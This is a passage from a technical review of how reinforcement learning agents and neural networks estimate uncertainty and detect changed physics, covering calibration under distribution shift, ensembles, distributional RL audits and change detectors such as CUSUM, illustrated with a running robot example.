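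The best policy in the epistemic POMDP may choose actions that are suboptimal in every possible environment. Suppose environments A and B are equally likely. Action 1 earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, action 2 does the reverse, and action 3 earns nothing in either. Action 3 is never the best choice for an agent that knows which environment it is in, but it is the best choice for an agent that doesn't know and has no memory, because the other two actions each lose half a point on average. Choosing action 3 is a simple form of abstention, which an agent trained only in A or only in B would learn never to use. Over a long episode, an agent with memory could do better by trying action 1 once and seeing what it earned.

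Gathering information can also help in the running example. Suppose the robot is at s = 0 and its motor may be reversed, so that b is either 1 or −1. A test push of 2 moves the robot about 2 cm one way or the other. If the noise is normally distributed, the direction of movement identifies the sign of b about 98% of the time. The push adds a penalty of 4 to one step, which is small compared with the effect of using a = −s with a reversed motor, which doubles the deviation at every step. But b was always 1 during training, so a test push could only lower the reward.

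Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game in which an agent has to name the type of clothing in a picture. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. The DQN agent learned one fixed answer for each picture, so on new pictures it was either right at once or repeated the same mistake. It would have done better to work through the labels from most to least likely. An agent that cannot remember its guesses should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square root of each label's chance of being right. If there are two possible labels, with chances of 80% and 20%, it should pick the likelier one two-thirds of the time. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 0.2 for an agent that tries the likelier label first and then the other. An agent that always gives the likelier label never gets one picture in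 five right.

In that game, the randomness of the best memoryless policy does reflect what the agent doesn't know. A general entropy bonus won't reproduce this, because it encourages randomness everywhere. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a branching maze whose exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. A wrong ending sends the agent back to the start. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first junction, then keeps to that side, and finds the exit on half its attempts. If a bonus leaves a 10% chance of a wrong turn at every later junction, the success rate falls to 19% in a maze with ten junctions along each path and to 7% in one with twenty.

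Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm, LEEP, represents the posterior crudely with four policies. Each trains on its own random sample of the training levels and is penalized for straying from a combination of all four. After training on 200 levels of each of four video games, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels of three games and equally well on the fourth. After training on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from, while LEEP avoided this decline.

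This kind of hedging protects the agent only in environments that have nonzero probability under the posterior. Similarly, training on b between 0.5 and 2.5 gave no protection against a reversed motor.

### Outputs far from the training data

A robot that loses control soon reaches states far from any in its training data. Two results on what networks output for such inputs appear to contradict each other.

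Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of classifier, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), becomes arbitrarily confident far from its training data. A ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the highest class score and the next grows steadily with distance. With two classes and a gap equal to half the distance from the origin, the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 88% at a distance of 4 and 99.995% at 20.

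The theorem holds in almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only slows the growth in confidence. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because confidence is high far from the data. In radial basis function networks, by contrast, units respond only near stored examples, and the class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

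A policy that chooses actions with a softmax can show the same effect. Suppose the robot can push only left or right, and it pushes towards the line with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its distance from the line in centimetres. The entropy is 0.69 on the line, 0.58 at 1 cm, 0.04 at 5 cm and practically zero at 70 cm. If the pushes are too strong and carry the robot further and further from the line, the entropy falls as the robot loses control.

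Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different tendency in networks that process images and text. Across eight datasets, the outputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the output that would do best on the training data if the network had to give the same output for every input. For a classifier, that output is the class frequencies in the training data, and for a network trained on squared error, it is the average target. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce internal features that align poorly with the network's weights, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's biases, the constants it adds whatever the input.

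The two results describe different ways of leaving the training data. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note. Kang and colleagues studied other changes to the inputs, such as noise or a different drawing style, and they assume inputs of limited size in their mathematical analysis. A policy that receives positions and speeds is therefore probably closer to the theorem's setting, while one that receives camera images is closer to the experiments of Kang and colleagues.

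Even with images, outputs only tend to drift toward the constant. They did not do so when an attacker had altered the images to fool the network, or when Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of faces and had a network estimate age. The age estimates rose away from the constant, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Where the drift does occur, designers can use it to make a system more cautious. Kang and colleagues gave a classifier 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. As images became noisier, the predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the system abstained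 more often. An ordinary classifier trained on the labels never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar.

Kang and colleagues left control problems with many steps to future work, and the constant output may not be safe in those problems. If a network were trained on squared error to imitate a = −s, its output would drift towards the average correction, which is zero. The robot would then stop correcting and slowly move off course. For a walking robot in mid-stride, the average motor command could cause a fall.

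### Predicted returns and a test of their accuracy

A value-based algorithm such as DQN normally learns one number for each action, its average *return* (the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less). *Distributional reinforcement learning* instead learns the whole distribution of returns. QR-DQN outputs a fixed set of quantiles, C51 assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns, and IQN can output any requested quantile. All three learn partly from their own predictions, because the target for an action combines the reward just received with the distribution predicted for the next state.

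The distributions could help a user weigh risks. Suppose action A always returns 5, while B returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both average 5, but B is riskier. A cautious user might rank actions by *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes. For the worst 10%, this is 5 for A and 0 for B. The spread of a distribution is supposed to describe randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), but errors in learning can also produce it.

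In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) compared an agent's predicted return distributions with the returns it got in simulation. For each test situation, Prasad restarted the game from saved copies 2,000 times for each of the agent's two highest-ranked actions. After the first action, the agent followed its usual policy until the game ended, for up to 1,000 steps. The resulting returns show the true distributions, apart from sampling error.

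The audit focuses on situations where caution could change the choice between the two actions. It takes the average gap between matching quantiles of their distributions (the Wasserstein distance) and subtracts the difference between their averages. For A and B above, the gap is 5 and the difference is 0, so the excess is 5. If B always returned 7, the gap and the difference would both be 2, the excess would be 0, and everyone would choose B. A positive excess means that each action is better at some quantiles, so the agent predicts a trade-off between risks.

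Prasad audited 33 training runs on three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. In each run, Prasad ranked 2,000 situations by predicted excess and tested 49 of them, spread across the ranking. The audit refutes a predicted trade-off if it is larger than sampling error in the measured excess could plausibly explain. It confirms one if the measured excess stands out from noise after a correction for the number of tests. The percentages below are for the top 2% of each ranking:

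| Algorithm | Refuted, Breakout | Refuted, Seaquest | Refuted, Asterix | Confirmed, whole ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% | 0 of 735 |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% | 0 of 441 |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% | 0 of 441 |

The correlation between predicted and measured excess was close to zero throughout. In some Breakout situations the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 restarts ended with the same return, yet the network still predicted a trade-off between the two actions.

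The refutation rates partly reflect the size of the predictions, since small ones are hard to refute. The audit refuted 79% of QR-DQN's largest predictions, and 81% after Prasad shuffled the predictions at random among the tested situations. The network was therefore no better than chance at matching its largest predictions to the right situations. There may also have been very few real trade-offs to predict, since the audit detected none in these games.

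An audit that confirms nothing might be faulty, and two earlier versions were. In the first, each saved copy of the game included its random-number generator, so every restart replayed the same future and all predicted risk looked false. The second used too few restarts and appeared to confirm two-thirds of the predictions, but those confirmations were all noise.

To check the final version, Prasad built a corridor where the agent chooses at each step between a safe 0.5 points and a gamble with the same average payoff. The agent could see the size of the gamble. The audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs, and the four it missed had gambles of size zero. With much smaller gambles, it confirmed 96–100% of the real trade-offs at every size. QR-DQN's predictions also correlated with the true risks, at 0.92 and 0.89 in the two versions. The audit and the network can therefore detect risk when it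 is visible and the gamble pays out immediately. Risk that emerges slowly from a game's dynamics may be harder to learn, and Prasad had no control with known answers for that case.

### Attempts to repair and use the predictions

More training did not make QR-DQN's top predictions on Breakout more accurate. The audit refuted 81% of them after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, although the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents that differed only in their random seed also predicted trade-offs in different places, which suggests that the predictions came from the training process rather than the game.

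Prasad tried three repairs. When QR-DQN was trained to maximise CVaR, the audit refuted 88–98% of its top predictions and confirmed none. Averaging an ensemble of five networks reduced the refutation rates to 81% on Breakout, 98% on Seaquest and 57% on Asterix, but the audit confirmed only eight predictions, all on Breakout. Rescaling the predictions to match measured values worked well in the corridor. On MinAtar, it lowered the refutation rate only by shrinking the top predictions to 12–22% of their original size, and the shrunken predictions identified no real trade-offs. A network can therefore pass a calibration check without providing useful information about risk.

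The advice was still sometimes useful. Prasad took the situations where QR-DQN predicted the strongest trade-offs and kept those where one action had a clearly better average over the worst 10% of outcomes (CVaR). This can happen without a trade-off, if one action is better throughout. On Breakout, the network's CVaR ranking picked the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing by average return. The corresponding figures were 34% and 63% on Seaquest, and 52% and 48% on Asterix. Each comparison used only 27 to 35 situations. C51's advice was worse than choosing by the average in all three games. Prasad found no way to tell from the network's outputs when its advice would help.

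The audit tested these agents in the environment where they had trained, so it shows that predicted risk can be wrong even when the physics stay the same, but not what happens to the predictions when the physics change. Prasad does not claim that the results carry over to world models, which predict future states or observations. A poor estimate of risk could still help detect a change in the physics if it reliably rose afterward.

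### Quantile spread when the pole gets longer

Stan (2025), in *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this idea. Stan trained QR-DQN to balance a pole on a cart with the pole length set to 0.5, then changed the length without retraining. The measure was the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted return, averaged over the second half of each episode. Stan ran 100 episodes at each length:

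| Pole length | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean spread | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2.18 | 2.64 | 2.19 | 1.45 | 1.03 |

Stan's rule raised an alarm if the spread was more than 0.01 above its value at the training length. It detected every change except those to 0.45 and 0.55, where missing the change would do little harm because the agent still balanced the pole for the full 500 steps. But the rule also raised an alarm at 0.1, where the agent also completed all 500 steps, so an alarm did not always mean the agent was failing.

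In the thesis's figures, spread peaks at a pole length of 2 and then falls by more than half as the pole grows to 20, which contradicts its conclusion that spread reliably increases with the size of the change. Spread could therefore signal a change without showing its size. Even its use as an alarm has little support so far, because Stan tested one trained agent in a task without random dynamics and did not measure how often the rule would raise false alarms. Prasad's finding that predictions vary between random seeds is another reason to test more agents. A wide spread could also be normal in a random environment.

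Like policy entropy, quantile spread depends only on the current state and action, so a change in physics cannot affect it until the change leads the agent into different states. At s = 3 in the running example, a perfectly trained network predicts that the next value of s² will average 1. It makes the same prediction after b changes from 1 to 2.2, although the true average is then about 14. Comparing the prediction with the next state could reveal the change after a single step.

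## Whether added uncertainty estimates stay calibrated under shift

Developers can estimate a network's uncertainty by rescaling its output probabilities after training or by comparing the predictions of several networks. Most tests of these methods involve labelling images or answering questions, and only a few concern physical systems.

### Temperature scaling, ensembles and dropout

*Temperature scaling* is the cheapest method. It divides a classifier's scores z by a constant T before applying the softmax:

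p = softmax(z/T)

After training, the developer chooses the T that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels on examples the network has not seen. Suppose a network with two classes tends to give its answer a probability of 0.95 but is right only 90% of the time. Setting T to 1.34 turns 0.95 into 0.90. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

A *deep ensemble* consists of M networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same task. Its prediction is the average of theirs:

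p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y|x)

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets many predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and averages the outputs with the same formula. Bayesians see both methods as approximations to an average over all the weights θ that the training data D leave plausible:

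p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

The average alone does not show whether the members disagree. If one member gives a class 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which is also the average of two members that both give 0.5. When the prediction is a number, such as the next state, each member can output a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². With μ̄ as the average of the means, the total variance is

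(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term is the noise the members predict, an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The second is *ensemble disagreement*, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If one member predicts that the robot will be 1 cm from its line and another predicts 3 cm, each with a noise variance of 1, both terms equal 1 and the total variance is 2.

### How to compute calibration error

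*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of predictions n in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a network predicts ten times whether the walking robot will slip:

| Bin | Confidence of each prediction | Average | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
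|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.75–1 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.23, or 0.20. This result depends on the bins. With a single bin, average confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE falls to 0.08 because the network's underconfidence in one group partly cancels its overconfidence in the other. A network that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.70 would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, which penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

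### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods under shift. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies of the test set distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, creating the shift by replacing a growing share of the category values in the data with random new ones.

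The table gives quartiles of the ECE over the shifted test sets. The lower quartile shows mild damage to calibration, and the upper quartile shows more serious damage. The ensembles had ten members.

| Method | CIFAR-10 images, lower quartile | CIFAR-10 images, upper quartile | ImageNet images, upper quartile | Advertisements, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
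| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and dropout do slightly better than the ensemble at the lower quartile, but the ensemble is clearly best at the upper quartile. On the advertisements, temperature scaling worsens calibration, and the ensemble is no better calibrated than a single network. However, the ensemble has the best Brier score on the advertisements until random values replace more than about 60% of the original values. Beyond that, dropout does better.

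No method kept its calibration as the shift grew, and good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to shifted data. Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on DNA sequences, including some from classes of bacteria that were absent from training. Even the best method was right in fewer than 65% of the cases where it gave its answer a probability of at least 90%.

Temperature scaling fails under shift because its correction is fitted to familiar data, and shifted data need a different one. If the two-class network above still outputs 0.95 on blurred images but is right only 60% of the time, a T of 1.34 lowers its confidence to 0.90. Lowering it to 0.60 would take a T of about 7.3, and finding that value takes labelled blurred images. An ensemble can adjust without those labels. Its members may disagree on a blurred image even if they agreed on the clean one, and their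 average is then less extreme. Ovadia and colleagues found that five members were enough for most of the benefit. When they doubled the number of filters in single networks, calibration under medium and strong shifts did not improve, so the ensemble's advantage does not come simply from having more parameters.

*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (Salvador, Voleti and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to choose T without labels from the new conditions. The method distorts labelled images at several intensities and finds the best T for each. It then measures the network's average confidence on the new, unlabelled images and uses the T from the distorted set whose average confidence is closest. In one example, the new images had an elastic distortion while the labelled ones were pixelated, yet the set with the closest average confidence also gave the lowest calibration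 error. The method relies on confidence falling when conditions change, so a network that was equally confident on concrete and clear ice would keep the T for concrete.

### Realistic shifts and newer methods

Artificial blur may be a poor guide to the changes that occur in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with more natural shifts. For example, they trained classifiers on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on mammograms from others, and used tissue samples from hospitals with different staining methods.

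For single networks, the most reliable improvement came from adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data. Roschewitz and colleagues added a number equal to about 10% of the calibration set, labelled each photograph as equally likely to belong to every class, and fitted T to the combined set. This improved calibration under shift across the datasets, even for medical images, which look nothing like the textures. It did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifts, but on several datasets it worsened calibration on ordinary data.

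Combining three networks also improved calibration under shift, whichever calibration method they used. But the texture photographs often made ensembles' calibration worse on both shifted and ordinary data, perhaps because combining networks and using the photographs together lowers confidence too far. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while applying it to the average tended to work better on ordinary data. The best calibration method therefore depends on whether the system will use one network or several, and on whether shifted or ordinary conditions matter more.

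Classifiers built on large pretrained image models were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to the pretraining rather than model size.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tried to prevent overconfidence during training. They observed that calibration is often best at an early stage, after which accuracy improves only a little while confidence keeps rising. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves the network at that early stage and uses it as a reference for the rest of training. The training objective is

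L = L(labels) + α · KL(early predictions ‖ current predictions) + β · KL(prototype predictions ‖ current predictions)

The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises the network for moving away from its early predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The third averages the early network's internal features for each class to get a prototype, then turns each example's similarity to the prototypes into probabilities. If an example lies between two prototypes, the probability is split between their classes, which discourages the final network from becoming certain about it.

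Xie and colleagues also tested the method on language models. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with several answers to choose from. They then tested it on the harder ARC-Challenge, on the science questions of SciQ, and on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge. The first column shows the ECE on ARC-Challenge when the model had also been fine-tuned on that dataset. All figures are percentages:

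| Method | ARC-Challenge, fine-tuned on it | ARC-Challenge, fine-tuned on ARC-Easy | SciQ, fine-tuned on ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.24 | 18.25 | 6.72 | 25.42 |
| Label smoothing | 15.23 | 18.69 | 4.98 | 21.82 |
| MIT-A | 6.52 | 16.81 | 6.64 | 21.83 |
| EDL | 11.25 | 13.27 | 2.32 | 18.40 |
| IB-EDL | 3.98 | 11.14 | 3.17 | 16.05 |
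| EUA-Cal | 3.60 | 9.25 | 2.50 | 12.48 |

Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less certain labels. MIT-A trains it on blends of examples, and the two EDL methods train it to output an amount of evidence for each answer. MIT-A is much better calibrated than EDL when the fine-tuning data match the test, but worse calibrated on the same questions after fine-tuning on ARC-Easy. With the same change in fine-tuning data, label smoothing goes from slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning to slightly worse. EUA-Cal has the lowest calibration error in three of the four columns, but its error on ARC-Challenge still rises from 3.6% to 9.25%. On CommonsenseQA it answers about 73% of questions correctly, so its ECE of 12.48% could mean an average confidence of around 86%.

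The comparison includes no ensembles, dropout or temperature scaling, so it does not show whether EUA-Cal is better than these methods. The shift is also modest, since every test consists of multiple-choice questions.

All the tests so far are prediction tasks without actions. A classifier's answer does not affect the next image it receives, whereas a robot's wrong correction changes the state from which it must act next. A second difference matters more for changed physics. Blurring a photograph of a cat changes the input but not the correct answer, which is still "cat". Salvador and colleagues define the shift they study as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. When a motor becomes stronger, the same state and action lead to a different next state, so the correct answer changes even though the input may be entirely familiar.

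### Tests on physical systems

Physical systems offer a closer comparison if a network has to predict what happens under new physics. Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, studied neural operators, networks that learn to solve partial differential equations. One such equation describes how heat spreads along a rod:

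∂u/∂t = k · ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the temperature at position x and time t, and k determines how fast heat spreads. The network receives k and outputs the temperatures. Mouli and colleagues trained it on values of k between 1 and 5 and tested it on values between 7 and 8.

One study compared an ensemble of ten networks against dropout, a network that outputs its own variance, and a Bayesian method that treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. The ensemble's error stayed within its stated range of three standard deviations. The other methods gave inaccurate solutions with ranges too narrow to include the true temperatures. Some failures occurred much closer to the training data. On an equation for melting, the Bayesian method was trained with a parameter between 0.6 and 0.7 and failed between 0.5 and 0.55. It reported high uncertainty at a point where the solution was accurate, and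 much lower uncertainty where the error was large.

Mouli and colleagues measured whether uncertainty is high where the error is high. Their score is close to 0 when the two match well and close to 1 when they are unrelated. On the heat equation, the ensemble scored 0.05 and the other methods about 0.8. Because the measure first rescales the uncertainties so that 95% of the errors fall within them, a method could give ranges ten times too narrow and still score 0. The score therefore shows only whether the uncertainties are in the right proportion to one another, which is a weaker property than calibration.

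Mouli and colleagues' explanation is that many different networks fit the training data almost perfectly but extrapolate differently to new values of k. The ten networks process even familiar inputs differently in their internal layers, but their last layers bring the outputs together. For an unfamiliar k, the last layers no longer do this, and the outputs diverge. Dropout and the Bayesian method explore only small variations on one network, so their predictions stay similar. Mouli and colleagues got much of the ensemble's benefit with less computation by giving one network several output layers and rewarding differences between those layers' weights.

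They also tested using the uncertainty to correct predictions. Physics requires certain totals to be conserved, so they adjusted each predicted solution until its total was right, making the largest changes where the stated uncertainty was highest. This reduced the error when the uncertainty was high in the right places. For the network that output its own variance, it made performance 1,300% worse in one test with only a small shift. Acting on a poor uncertainty estimate can therefore be worse than having none.

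In these experiments the network receives k as an input. When k rises to 7, this value was absent from training, so the outputs of the network's members can diverge. If k were hidden, the input would be the same as in training and every member would output the old solution.

The evidence from reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues trained agents to find a goal in two connected rooms and to land a simulated spacecraft. The agents' networks predicted the return of each action. Some networks had ten output heads on shared layers, a form of ensemble that takes less computation than separate networks, and others used dropout. The researchers used the variance of the predictions as the uncertainty estimate and classified an input as unfamiliar if its variance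 was more than one standard deviation above the training average.

After training, Sedlmeier and colleagues moved the start and goal positions, or the landing pad, increasingly far from their original places. The ensembles detected larger changes more reliably, with an F1 score of up to 0.903 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of changed cases detected). With dropout, detection quality had no clear relation to the size of the change. But the agents received the goal or pad position as part of the state, so these were unfamiliar inputs too, and the physics stayed the same throughout.

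### Learned models of dynamics

A dynamics model, or *world model*, predicts the next state from the current state and action, and an agent can use it to plan. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of high disagreement in an ensemble of such models, which is that the model is extrapolating beyond its training data. Some agents deliberately explore the situations where disagreement is highest to learn from them.

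Recent tests suggest that disagreement between models indicates prediction error only under some conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compares the disagreement among five models with their prediction errors. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but 0.027, or practically none, when the actions were random. It also weakened as the starting situation or the later actions moved away from the training data. Disagreement was therefore least useful for ranking errors on unfamiliar actions, where a planner would need it most. The paper adds that even when uncertainty estimates rank errors well, this does not make them calibrated.

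*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tests the calibration of a robot dynamics model by comparing the share of outcomes that should fall inside its predicted intervals with the share that does. As the title indicates, uncertainty estimates can rank predictions correctly and still be too large or too small. The tests include ensembles of five on only four independent trajectories of 400 steps.

A model predicts many steps ahead by feeding each predicted state back in as the next input. An ensemble can do this by continuing from the average prediction at each step or by letting each member follow its own path, and *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* examines both. The choice can change how much the members disagree. In the running example, suppose one member has learned b = 0.9 and another b = 1.1, and the robot starts at s = 0 and applies a = 1 ten times. If each member follows its own path, they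 predict 9 cm and 11 cm. If both continue from the average, they start the tenth step at 9 cm and predict 9.9 cm and 10.1 cm, so the same two members disagree by a tenth as much.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends measuring disagreement and interval coverage over increasingly long predictions as well as single steps. It also notes that uncertainty estimates can fail under shift, so developers should check them in the rare conditions where the planner will rely on them.

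### Agreement on the wrong law

An ensemble's members can agree on an answer that the training data determined but that is now out of date. Their disagreement is useful when the data don't determine the answer. In the running example, suppose each member has to learn both coefficients in s' = m·s + b·a + e, and the training data contain only the policy's own actions, a = −s. These data determine only that m − b = 0. One member may learn m = b = 1 and another m = b = 0.5. Both predict 0 for the next state as long as the robot follows its policy. If the robot considers doing nothing (a = 0) at s = 3, they predict 3 and 1.5. The disagreement correctly indicates that the robot has not tried this action in this state.

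Exploration removes that ambiguity. Suppose the developer adds random noise z with variance 1 to the actions during training, so that a = −s + z. The data now determine m, but for simplicity suppose the members are given m = 1. The average of a² is 3, so 10,000 steps estimate b with a standard error of 1/√30,000, or about 0.006. If each member trains on its own 10,000 steps, they all learn a b close to 1.

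The robot then goes into service without the random variation, and b has changed to 1.8. At s = 3 it applies a = −3. The ensemble members predict a next state of about 0, and their predictions differ by only about 0.02 cm. Almost all of the predicted variance comes from the ordinary noise, which has variance 1, so the ensemble's 95% interval runs from −1.96 to 1.96. The actual next state is 3 − 1.8 × 3 + e = −2.4 + e, which falls inside that interval only 33% of the time.

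The interval contains the outcome more often when the robot is near its line, where it applies little correction. The prediction is always about 0, so the prediction error equals the next state. At b = 1.8, the variance of the state settles at 2.78 (a standard deviation of 1.67), so the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 contains about 76% of outcomes averaged over all states. It contains 91% at b = 1.5 and 94.5% at b = 1.2.

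The ensemble's disagreement does not reveal the problem, because it depends on the size of the action and on how much the members' values of b differ. Those values are fixed after training, and the typical size of the action is 1.67 at b = 1.8, compared with 1.73 during training with exploration. The ensemble therefore disagrees about as much as it did on its training data. The variance of the prediction error, however, has risen from 1 to 2.78, so a detector can score that error instead.

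More ensemble members or more training data from the old conditions would not help. With a million steps, the standard error of b falls to 0.0006, and the members' estimates cluster even more tightly around the wrong value. An exact Bayesian calculation that assumed b never changes would give the same interval, so the error comes from that assumption, not from the ensemble's approximation. An ensemble trained only on the old conditions does not represent Young's mechanism-reducible uncertainty.

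If the change is large enough, the robot eventually reaches unfamiliar states. At b = 2.2, when the robot is 70 cm from its line, the predictions of the simple members above still differ by only about 0.4 cm, while the robot's next position is about 84 cm from the line on the other side. Neural networks would probably disagree more at such distances, where their training data doesn't constrain them, but the robot would already have lost control by then.

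A developer can deliberately make the members' predictions differ by training each member under different physics. Suppose five members learn in simulators where b is 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8. At s = 3, their predictions have a variance of 2.88. Adding the noise brings the total variance to 3.88, and the 95% interval extends about 3.9 cm to either side of 0. At b = 1.8, this interval contains the next state 93% of the time, compared with 33% before. On concrete, where b is still 1, the interval is nearly twice as wide as it should be and contains practically every outcome. The method therefore improves calibration after the change but worsens it before the change, as happened with many of the image classifiers. The wider interval also helps only with changes of roughly the size the developer anticipated. At b = 3 and s = 3, it contains the next state about 2% of the time.

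## Detecting changed dynamics from the agent's own experience

A working robot produces a record of states, actions and next states. This record contains evidence about the physics even when the policy's outputs and the ensemble's disagreement contain none. The larger prediction errors at b = 1.8 are an example. A detector uses the record to compute a score for each step, and the changes it can detect depend mostly on which parts of the record it receives.

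### States, time windows and prediction errors

The simplest detectors score each state by how unusual it would have been in normal operation. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a state x lies from the average training state μ, relative to the usual spread of the variables and the correlations between them (Σ):

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

In the running example the training states have mean 0 and variance 1, so z is s², and a deviation of 3 cm scores 9. *Kernel density estimation* places a small bump on every training state, adds up the bumps, and gives a high score where their total height is low. It works better than the Mahalanobis distance when normal states form several clusters. If a robot arm works only at two benches, the midpoint between them has the smallest Mahalanobis distance, even though the arm never stops there. The density at the midpoint is low, so a kernel density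 detector would flag it.

Other detectors compute statistics over the last few states, such as their mean, their range or the correlation between consecutive values. At b = 1.8, where the robot overcorrects, consecutive states have a correlation of −0.8, compared with 0 during training.

Detectors based on a dynamics model compare each new state with the one the model predicted from the previous state and action. They can therefore give even a familiar state a high anomaly score if it differs from the prediction.

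The table shows what each kind of detector has to work with in the running example. The dynamics model assumes b = 1 throughout.

| Situation | Variance of the state | Correlation of neighbouring states | Variance of the prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (b = 1, a = −s) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Motor too strong (b = 1.8, a = −s) | 2.78 | −0.8 | 2.78 |
| Weak motor, but the policy compensates (b = 0.5, a = −2s) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
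| Noise correlated from step to step (b = 1, a = −s) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Log records each position ten steps late (b = 1, a = −s) | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The motor that is too strong changes all three quantities. If the motor weakens and an adaptive policy doubles its corrections, the states look exactly as they did in training, and only the prediction error changes. Correlated noise, such as gusts of wind that last several steps, makes neighbouring states alike, but the prediction error looks normal because each gust is of ordinary size. The late log is a recording fault rather than a change in the physics. It pairs each action with the wrong state, so only the prediction error changes.

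Combining the methods can fill some of these gaps. Under correlated noise, the prediction errors have a correlation of 0.8, so window statistics computed on the errors would detect every fault in the table. But no method can detect a change in b while the robot applies no correction.

A single step is weak evidence in any case. With the strong motor, a random step after the change shows a larger deviation than a random step before it only 66% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.66. Many detectors therefore accumulate evidence. The *cumulative sum* method (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, keeps a running total g. At each step it adds the score x, subtracts the normal average m and a small allowance k, and never lets the total fall below zero:

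g ← max(0, g + x − m − k)

Under normal conditions, g stays near zero, but a lasting change makes it rise. The alarm threshold has to be chosen separately.

### Predicting what comes next

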